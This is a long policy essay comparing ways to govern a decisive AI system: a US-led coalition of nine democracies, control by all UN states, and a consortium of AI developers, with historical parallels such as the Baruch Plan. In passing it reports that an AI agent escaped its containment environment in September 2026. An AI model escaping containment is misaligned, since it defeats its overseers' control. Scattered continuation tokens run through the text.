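The United States keeps two thirds of the votes as long as there are no more than 78 in total. If states in good standing vote, other countries need to buy just over 1 of the 23 percentage points to bring it below two thirds. If those states don't vote, other countries need to buy more than 11. The project would sell its shares in stages, so if unsold shares don't count, the United States would have more than two thirds of the votes on the first day.

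In all these cases, the condition on founders would be the only voting rule restraining Washington. Both the summary and the detailed version of Forethought's proposal include this condition. But the draft treaty in the appendix, which governments would adapt and sign, omits it and requires only two thirds of the vote share for a major decision. The draft also leaves out the split weights and the kill switches.

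This may well be an oversight, since MacAskill says he is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. Even so, a United States with two thirds of the votes could amend the treaty, rewrite the limits on the AI's specification and release or deploy models as it liked. It could also turn away new members, including countries whose purchases would have brought its share back below two thirds. Adding the missing condition would prevent most of this. Amendments are major decisions, so the United States could not remove the condition later without the support of five partners.

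### Why Washington might accept

The United States would give up fairly little under MacAskill's plan. He assumes that the most likely alternative is American domination of AI, and his terms would preserve most of that dominance. In return, allies would share the cost, contribute researchers and help the project get priority access to advanced chips. They might agree to sell the best chips only to the project. MacAskill also thinks that some American researchers would rather join an international project than a purely national one, and would accept stricter security to do so.

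One proposal is for a few democracies to reach an agreement among themselves and then bargain with the United States together, using threats as well as offers. They could refuse to supply it with chipmaking machines, or supply China instead. They could close their markets to American AI, or build a rival project on the model of Airbus, which European countries set up partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners. At the extreme, some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

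MacAskill admits that many of these threats are far from anything governments would consider today. He expects that to change if governments believe that AGI is near and that losing the race means total disempowerment. He also thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the demands on Washington are modest.

However, the same beliefs would change American behaviour too. Leaders who expect an intelligence explosion have more reason to fear their allies' threats, but also more reason to want the system for themselves. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as just another technology on the scale of electricity or the internet. In that case, sharing the cost would be a bigger part of the coalition's appeal, but the savings might not persuade a government to accept foreign vetoes.

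One motive for the original Intelsat, competition with a rival for the loyalty of other countries, may be returning. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a draft American letter in August 2026 warned 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's AI framework. But Washington offered its partners votes in the 1960s, and so far it has sought their loyalty on AI without offering them any.

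### Whether allies would check one another

MacAskill gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to resist dictatorship better than a single democracy. First, each government would fear domination by the others, so it would probably demand checks and balances. Second, few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want it than one leader chosen at random.

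A made-up example shows how strong the second argument could be. Suppose one democratic leader in ten would take absolute power given the chance, and whether one of the nine founders' leaders would do so is independent of whether the others would. A purely American project would have a 10 percent chance of being controlled by such a leader. The chance that the American president and at least five of the eight partners' leaders would all take absolute power is about 1 in 23,000.

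Authoritarian movements spread from country to country, and a president could bribe or threaten other governments into going along, so leaders are less independent than the calculation assumes. More importantly, the calculation covers only major decisions. On all other decisions, the United States has a majority by itself, so its government determines the outcome.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also cites a survey across 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, the figure was 31 percent. That is still worrying, and citizens' survey answers are a poor guide to what a leader would do if they could take control of a decisive AI system.

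The partners would be most useful against a leader who still needed their agreement. If the treaty included the condition on founders, an American president who wanted the AI to be loyal to the White House would have to get five partners to accept a change in its specification. But a president could bypass that vote by sending troops into the data centres.

### Holding the leader to the deal

MacAskill designed the kill switches and split weights in case the United States builds AGI with its partners and then takes over the data centres. Half the project's computing power would be on American soil. If the partners could shut it down remotely, the United States would gain little by seizing it, at least until American engineers found a way round the switches.

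He doubts that Washington would accept this. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he describes a milder version suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If each country owned the chips on its territory, the United States would keep half the project's computing power after a break with everyone else, which might be plenty.

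Splitting the weights would protect only the stored copy, because a model has to be decrypted before it can run. To protect the working copy once six founders had approved a deployment, the project would also need chips that hid the weights from their operators, including the staff of American data centres.

The partners' other source of power is the supply chain. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is one of the companies that nobody can currently replace. The United States therefore depends on its allies far more for AI chips than it did for satellites, when it had nearly all the technology it needed.

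However, the most important chip manufacturer, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which MacAskill leaves out of the founders to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", as it does in the World Trade Organization, and might get cheaper equity in exchange for providing factories. But it would not have a founder's veto, so the eight partners could not count on it to join them in cutting off the United States.

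Refusing to sell chips also does not affect those already installed. The allies' leverage would shrink as the project bought hardware, and would be weakest once it had enough to build superintelligence, when they would need it most. Better algorithms would weaken it further. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this point about controls on computing power, and recommends that democracies instead admit to their markets only AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. This could work on companies, which need customers, but a government on the verge of a decisive advantage would have much less to fear from losing export sales.

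An episode in June 2026 gives some idea of how the United States treats allies that have no control over an AI system. Anthropic had given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, then its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026). The government later lifted the restrictions. The episode shows that a promise of access gives allies little security if the leading country can withdraw it at will. It doesn't show whether the United States would break a treaty, because no treaty had promised the allies access.

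Winter-Levy recommends that countries look for chokepoints in the supply chain, which would be most valuable if progress is fast and the best systems stay far ahead of the alternatives. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Both aims are more modest than constraining a superpower that already has a decisive system.

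The United States leads a coalition on AI supply chains called Pax Silica, which Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes as a non-binding declaration of intent. The member list that The National (2026) published in June included seven of MacAskill's nine founders, all but Canada and New Zealand. It also included Qatar, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so the United States evidently does not require its AI partners to be democracies. In November the United States and nine partners, including India, agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). This could become the basis for joint control, but it could equally tie the allies' chip industries to a project that the United States runs alone.

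### A roster of nine countries

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9 percent of the world's population. MacAskill calls the arrangement "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world and says he isn't happy about it. He defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, assuming that the United States is indispensable and would not accept less influence. He also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition adds more moral diversity than expanding the coalition to every other country would.

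Many of the people left out live in democracies, including India, Brazil, France and Taiwan, none of which would be founders. Holding elections may make a government's claim to a key more respectable, but under this plan a government earns a key by sharing intelligence with Washington or making something Washington needs.

MacAskill also worries that the project would be bureaucratic and make bad decisions, and that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He has become more hesitant since first writing the plan, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. Forethought published the work as unfinished research that it does not plan to pursue.

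The draft treaty also has no rule for a founder that stops being a democracy. The other members could try to expel it by amending the treaty, which would take two thirds of the votes. That might work against a small founder, but not against the United States, which could veto its own expulsion.

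## Control by all states

If nine countries founded a project, the other 184 members of the United Nations would have no founder's key, though what it built would affect their people too. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Such harm could also reach countries that hold no key.

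In his opening speech to a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that most nations have had no say in decisions about AI that will shape their futures (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Later that month, in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), he told a conference in Shanghai that such technology "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He was asking for nations to have a say in setting rules, which is much less than holding a key to a particular system, but his reasons apply to keys too.

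The case for control by all states rests on two reasons, that everyone bears the risk and that states are sovereign equals, but they imply different shares of influence. Under what philosophers call the all-affected principle, people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, so India, with about 1.46 billion people, should have far more influence than Tuvalu, with about 10,000. Sovereign equality would give both states the same influence. The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members, which means no state, however large, has a general right to command another. A decisive AI system would end that equality in practice, so a strict defender of sovereignty could argue that nobody may build one until every state agrees.

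Requiring unanimity would give each of 193 governments a veto. If each independently accepted 90 percent of proposals, all of them would accept about one proposal in 700 million. A body of all states therefore has to let some states outvote others if it is to make decisions, and most of the debate is about which states should be able to do so.

### Four ways to divide the votes

Eric Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* calls the variety of voting rules "bewildering", but four basic forms cover most of what a universal AI body might use. It could give each state one vote, as the UN General Assembly does. It could weight votes by population, or by what each state pays, as the World Bank roughly does. Or an assembly of all states could elect a smaller council to take most decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has a similar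 board of 35. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and all member states elect the other 22, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

The table compares Tuvalu and India under each form. The contributions row uses members' shares of the UN's regular budget. The council row is based on three assumptions: the AI body copies the IAEA's board, India always holds one of the 13 reserved seats, and the 180 states without a reserved seat take equal turns in the other 22. Tuvalu would then serve about one year in eight.

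| How the body divides votes | Tuvalu's share | India's share | One Tuvaluan's influence, in multiples of one Indian's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.52% | 0.52% | 146,000 |
| By population | 0.00012% | 17.8% | 1 |
| By contribution | 0.001% | 1.1% | 130 |
| Elected council | 0.35% (average) | 2.9% | 18,000 |

If every state has one vote, people in small states have far more voting power than people in large ones. The 129 least populous UN members would make up a two-thirds majority while representing less than a tenth of the world's population. An elected council reduces this disparity only because it favours powerful states. In a real election, Tuvalu would probably win a seat much less often than one year in eight.

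Weighting votes by contributions to the UN budget would mostly favor wealthy states. The United States pays 22 percent and China about 20, so together they would have more than two fifths of the votes, and each American would have more than 80 times the voting weight of each Indian. Tuvaluans would also have a high voting weight per person, but only because the UN charges every member at least 0.001 percent of its budget.

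Population weighting treats people equally on paper. But governments would cast the votes, so China's unelected leaders would wield the shares of 1.4 billion people. Seven countries would also have a majority between them. The European Union's council of ministers softens this problem with a double test, under which most laws need the support of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the population. A worldwide version would need 107 states. However, India and China together have almost exactly 35 percent of the world's people, so if both refused, a proposal would need practically every other country. (The EU guards against this by requiring at least four states to block a law.)

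Forethought describes a general trade-off in which majority voting makes decisions easy but puts off states that expect to lose, while weighted voting attracts powerful states but leaves weak ones open to exploitation. Powerful states accepted equal votes in the General Assembly partly because its resolutions would not bind them. They would have much more to fear from an assembly that directed a decisive AI system. With 193 equal keys and a two-thirds threshold, it would take 65 refusals to block a decision, and the United States and China would have only two keys between them. If they built the system and handed it over, the other members could vote to use it against them.

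### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to an international authority if certain conditions were met. The idea came from a State Department report that March. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had concluded that inspections alone could not stop countries from making bombs in secret. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI, reports that they wanted a UN body to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The body would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

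Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to represent the United States, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), the text of his speech, proposes an authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only this authority could research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to lead the field to recognise cheating.

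A monopoly also makes inspection simpler. If only the authority may run a dangerous plant, an inspector who finds another one doesn't have to work out what it is for. Similarly, if only an AI authority were allowed to train models above a certain size, inspectors would not need to tell a superintelligence project from a commercial one, but private development at the frontier would end.

Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the rules. He estimated that a country might have a bomb within a year of seizing one of the authority's plants, and said there would be no time for a long debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the system of control was working. He did not propose a voting rule for the authority, so it was unclear which states would direct it.

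Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later. He proposed that every country renounce atomic weapons and destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. Baruch's began with a survey of Soviet resources, during which the United States would keep its bombs and could still back out. Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union had no secret programme. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, information about its uranium reserves and about the state of its research, both of which it had kept secret. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both before Washington decided whether to go ahead.

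At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and so saw little urgency. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union, a problem that no voting rule could have fixed.

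Soviet officials had some reason to distrust the UN as well, because the United States and its allies dominated it. One of their scientific advisers predicted that any international authority would probably be American in practice. Giving every state an equal vote does not make a body neutral if one country can usually count on most of the others to vote with it.

Several critics thought Baruch's great effort to abolish the veto was a waste of time. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would be free to respond however they liked, including by war, regardless of the voting rules. A vote for punishment would matter little if nobody could inflict it. This criticism is even stronger for AI, because once a country had sole control of a decisive system, an assembly could condemn that country unanimously but do nothing to stop it.

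The episode shows that governments will consider radical schemes when a technology frightens them enough, even if they have a monopoly on it. But American support was shallow. Baruch's team wanted a deal only if the United States gave up nothing substantial, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

Most of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list between nuclear technology and AI make AI harder to control. Private companies develop AI, it already has great commercial value, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than a dangerous model. Extra nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can survive an attack and retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. The diplomats of 1946 had already seen Hiroshima, while an AI treaty may have to come before any comparable disaster.

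Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union might have found a balanced bargain more easily in 1946 if they had been equally strong. This is one reason to be more hopeful about AI, where China is far closer to the United States than the Soviet Union was in atomic weapons, so neither would have to disarm first.

### Chambers for the seabed

Governments created a global authority over deep-sea mining before the industry existed. The International Seabed Authority, founded in 1994, regulates mining in international waters and is supposed to share the proceeds among its members. Each member has one vote in its assembly, and a council of 36 members issues the licences.

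The council protects powerful minorities by dividing its members into chambers. Four seats go to large consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, four to the largest investors in seabed mining, and four to countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. The remaining 24 go mostly to developing countries. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the whole council and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three of the four investors can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support, though no country has more than one vote.

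An AI authority could have separate chambers for countries with frontier developers, countries that make chips, and countries that have neither. This would give the leading states a collective veto without letting any one of them block a decision alone.

The Seabed Authority's carefully balanced council did not win over the United States, which has never joined the Authority. Reagan rejected the original treaty in 1982 over several of its mining provisions. The 1994 revision met many of his objections and guaranteed the United States a council seat if it joined. Clinton signed it, but the Senate has never consented to ratification, and some opponents object to any international body having power over American companies. Forethought, in what it describes as a rough note by a non-expert, attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting, but that is at most part of the reason.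 In April 2025 Trump told officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, without waiting for the Authority. Even a carefully balanced council has little power over a country that can do the work itself and has not agreed to the rules.

### What the UN and the G20 do now

No international body with universal or broad membership has authority over an AI system, and no current UN or G20 proposal would create one.

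The UN has set up two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They publish a yearly summary of the evidence, which must be "non-prescriptive". The Dialogue brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days, and its co-chairs write a summary. Neither body may deal with military AI, so neither can address the decision outsiders would care about most, which is whether to use a decisive system against them.

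Even this modest arrangement met some opposition. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but it later appointed the panel's members by a recorded vote of 117 to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

Giving 193 states a seat at the Dialogue does address a gap. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) observes that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most important international work on AI. Natorski also finds that states keep the final say over what such bodies agree, and that the resulting commitments are mostly soft law, which nobody can enforce.

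Britain wants to go somewhat further through the G20, whose members are 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. About half the world's states are represented in it, either directly or through one of the two unions. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

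These commitments would be useful, particularly if the independent checks covered models not yet released. But a government that signed would still decide for itself, or let its companies decide, whether to train or use a system. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

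G20 members can agree on AI when the commitments are weak. In September 2026 they, including China and Russia, backed an American framework for light regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The US Department of Commerce's *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026) sets out voluntary objectives, and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) explains that the framework favours existing regulators over new ones. After the 2025 G20 summit, Deccan Herald reported that Washington had rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI.

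### Bargaining as a bloc

One objection to an authority run by all states is that the leading states would refuse to join, leaving it with no frontier system to control. These states would lose the most power under equal voting, and they least need other states' permission.

Smaller states can reply that they could bargain as a group. Countries other than the United States and China have nearly four fifths of the world's people and produce more than half of its output. Like the American allies, they could threaten to close their markets to AI companies outside the treaty, but their threat would cover many more customers. They could also refuse to host those companies' data centres.

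The history of trade negotiations gives this reply mixed support. In 1964 developing countries won their own UN trade forum, UNCTAD, which was the first organisation with formal voting by political blocs. But the main trade rules stayed in a separate agreement, the GATT, which rich countries preferred. When some GATT members resisted new commitments in the 1990s, the major traders withdrew and founded the World Trade Organization under a new treaty. Everyone else had to accept its terms or lose the benefits of the old agreement with those countries. In that case, the threat to leave worked much better for the major traders than for the more numerous developing countries.

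A bloc also has to hold together while the leading states offer its members separate deals. Some governments have already chosen a side. Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia are among the 29 founders of a Chinese-led AI organisation based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Others have joined the American-led Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan has joined both.

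If the bloc held together, it would do best to bargain early, because its leverage would fade, as the allies' would. It could plausibly get inspections, a share of the benefits and seats on a council. The United States and China are much less likely to accept equal votes over a decisive system. They would probably demand weighted votes, reserved seats or vetoes before joining, and each concession would make the universal authority more like a great-power body with an assembly attached.

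## Control by a consortium of AI developers

Under a developer consortium, the leading AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would keep control of a decisive AI system and make some decisions together. A group of governments that wanted control would first have to get the system from whoever built it, at present probably a company.

AI developers already have the model weights, so nobody would have to hand them over. Their researchers know what the models can do and have watched them misbehave. The companies can also act within hours. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. The company needed no treaty or vote to do this. Bostrom argues that the faster AI advances, the more will depend on the judgement of the people in charge, much as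 an army relies on its field commanders and can't wait for new regulations.

The members would also be competitors, so each would have the expertise to notice when another was being reckless and a commercial reason to speak up. It is less clear whether they would let each other inspect their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing to test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage before it collapsed. By mid-September 2026 OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinted that a joint plan was coming. But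 Oreskovic (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that nobody had explained what a pause would cover or how the companies would monitor one another.

### Where the authority would come from

A company that owns a model is normally free not to sell it and not to train a bigger one. A consortium can therefore restrain its members simply, through a contract that obliges them to hold back, though the contract would not bind anyone else. Chinese models are only about three months behind, so American companies that paused together for much longer than that could lose their lead.

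Owning a decisive system is a much weaker justification for using it on other people than for leaving it unused. Someone who owns a bulldozer may leave it in the yard, but may not drive it through a neighbour's house.

A government could give a consortium wider authority by law. *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has been promoting an industry body modelled on FINRA. FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, but brokers who deal with the public have to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. A similar body for AI could bind every developer in the country, including unwilling ones. The state could also withdraw the body's authority, having granted it.

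Anthropic's chief executive has also moved towards legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would need government support, with antitrust law being one obstacle. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over the work of improving itself. Anthropic has taken some first steps voluntarily, but the law would also apply to its competitors.

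### Limits that each company enforces on itself

The loosest kind of consortium would agree on common limits and trust each member to obey them. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested something like this as one of two ways to coordinate the leading projects. Developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year, or major governments could set up a project for existing efforts to join.

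A new international body, similar to the IAEA, would support the yearly limit. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment once a project passed a certain level of capability or computing power. Companies would start by voluntarily following some of the rules it would later set. OpenAI also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

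The limit that OpenAI called for in November 2026 would instead be set relative to people's abilities, and could rise as those abilities grew and safety methods improved. The 2023 proposal included an inspector, but Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the new limit should start, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

Without a consortium, companies face something like the trust dilemma between states, because none of them can see whether the others have stopped. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and a company that suspected its rivals of cheating would be less willing to pause again.

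### Measuring the limit

A common limit also needs a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. Its perplexity over the two words is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4, so on average it is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely words. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is (1/(*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*). Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

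Perplexity has one clear advantage over the limits on computing power in Scher and colleagues' treaty, because it reflects improvements in algorithms, which weaken those limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who makes roughly this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

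Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could game it easily, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. A company could stop pretraining just before its loss reached the limit and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning.

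Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If this held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would stretch a year's progress to about 23 months (16 to 34). Ivanov treats this as the most a cap could achieve, and doubts that the result applies directly to companies under a cap, since they would put all their effort into whatever it didn't cover. Even so, an extra eleven months would be valuable to people trying to make a system safe.

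### A board with a veto

The companies could create a board that had to approve any release or very large training run, rather than trusting each member to stop itself. The board would have to guard against dangerous projects without letting members block each other for commercial reasons.

Suppose five companies join, and the other four vote on each member's runs. Delaying a competitor is good for business, so each of the four objects to 20 percent of safe runs. Danger is hard to spot, so each objects to only 50 percent of dangerous ones. If they judge independently, the results depend on how many objections it takes to block a run:

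| Objections needed to block a run | Safe runs that go ahead | Dangerous runs that the board stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 94% |
| 2 | 82% | 69% |
| 3 | 97% | 31% |

With these invented numbers, a rule of two objections looks like a reasonable compromise. Real companies would be less independent. If they were all desperate to train larger models, they might approve each other's runs, and no threshold would help much. They would also have a common interest in keeping new competitors out.

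The board would also need a way to enforce a refusal. Members could encrypt their weights and give the board part of the key, or let outside evaluators work on site and report breaches. But to judge a training run properly, the board would have to see how the company plans to do it, which is what the company least wants its competitors to know. The board could hire its own staff to examine the plans and tell the members only what they needed for a vote. The members would then depend heavily on the staff's judgement and lose some of the benefit of having rivals check one another.

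### Merging the projects

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed. According to 新智元's account of the report, one was for the largest AI companies to merge, or to do their research through one joint entity, which would supply new models to cooperating countries. Altman seemed to prefer another, an international inspectorate like the IAEA. In the third scenario, one company would get far enough ahead to cut off everyone else's computing power. Altman called that a bad outcome and said he had included it only for completeness.

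A merged project could slow down at a dangerous moment without worrying that another member would overtake it. But the members would no longer compete or have separate systems to compare, so the consortium would lose much of the mutual scrutiny that made it attractive. The merger would also put a single board in charge of the most capable AI. The old companies could each keep a key, but they might no longer act independently after a few years of sharing staff and data centres.

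In November 2023, after firing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but Amodei declined both, according to a Reuters report that 新智元 recounts. A merger would be harder to arrange now because the two companies' investors would have a lot to disagree about. By October 2026 Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in its stock market listing, and OpenAI was raising about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion.

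In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it, without requiring a merger. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

It is unclear whether this promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out OpenAI's guiding principles in April, does not mention it, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. But the principles don't withdraw the promise either, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. The closest statement in them is that OpenAI expects to sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, though a company could do that and then go back to competing.

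Even if the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a competitor still stands, OpenAI would decide for itself whether that competitor had the right values and was close enough to AGI. If several companies were near the frontier, each could honestly believe that it was the safest and that the others should assist it. The Charter also doesn't specify whether OpenAI would have any say over the project it helped.

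### Shares in one listed company

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would let outsiders buy a share of control. In its fullest version, one publicly traded company, which he calls AGI Corp, would lead AGI development from the United States. Individuals, pension funds and governments around the world could buy its shares, with any one country limited to perhaps 20 percent. AGI Corp could buy its competitors, and friendly governments could help it by restricting competitors' access to chips. Bostrom also describes a version with several companies, which is closer to the present situation, and doesn't choose between the two versions.

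The model relies on property law, which is older and better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI. Powerful shareholders would have a reason to protect the company from seizure, and foreign rivals could invest in it instead of sabotaging it. Bostrom also thinks the model could be adopted immediately. But he intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence, so it might have to be replaced at about the time a decisive system appeared.

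Owning part of the company need not bring much control. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, three classes of shares with equal rights to profits but 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy Class A. Classes B and C might be only for citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI, with Class C going to founders and other key parties. If the company issued 70 percent of its shares as Class A, 29 percent as Class B and 1 percent as Class C, the votes would look like this:

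| Class | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5.1% |
| B | 29% | 21.3% |
| C | 1% | 73.5% |

A country that bought 20 percent of the company, all in Class A shares, would have 1.5 percent of the votes. Bostrom says that ideally both profits and votes should be widely spread, but selling shares worldwide does not guarantee this.

Suppose instead that every share has one vote and that people buy shares in proportion to their wealth. The richest 1 percent of the world's people would get almost half the votes, because they own almost half the wealth. Bostrom defends this by comparing it with a project owned by the US government. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so if they shared control of that project equally, each would have about 24 times what an equal split among everyone in the world would give them, and non-Americans would have nothing. If America's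 share of world wealth is roughly its share of world output, 26 percent, the average American would have about 6 times an equal share of AGI Corp, and foreigners would have 74 percent of the votes. Compared with the government project, rich foreigners would gain the most. A foreign family with no savings would still have nothing, unless a government or charity bought shares on its behalf.

Bostrom also compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for the American project. By the same formula, a project that gave equal influence to everyone in MacAskill's nine founding countries and none to anyone else would score 0.91. So the model looks more equal than American nationalisation, but not clearly more equal than a coalition of allies.

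People who already own shares would gain influence if the company succeeded. In the United States, the richest 1 percent own about 35 percent of all wealth but 54 percent of publicly traded shares. If Americans' holdings in AGI Corp were distributed like publicly traded shares and came to be worth as much as everything else Americans owned, the top 1 percent would have 44.5 percent of the country's wealth and could buy a larger part of any new shares. Governments could offset some of this by taxing the profits.

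Shareholders would share power with the company's host government in what Bostrom describes as "a kind of dual veto". The company could refuse to build something, and the government could ban it from building or selling something else. In an emergency, the company could block a project by doing nothing, whereas the government would have to find out about a project in time to stop it. The government might also be able to order the company to cooperate. Other countries would have no veto unless the arrangement included extra safeguards, such as Bostrom's remote switches for data centres. Large investors with stakes in several AI companies could also weaken the arrangement by helping those companies collude.

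### Access without authority

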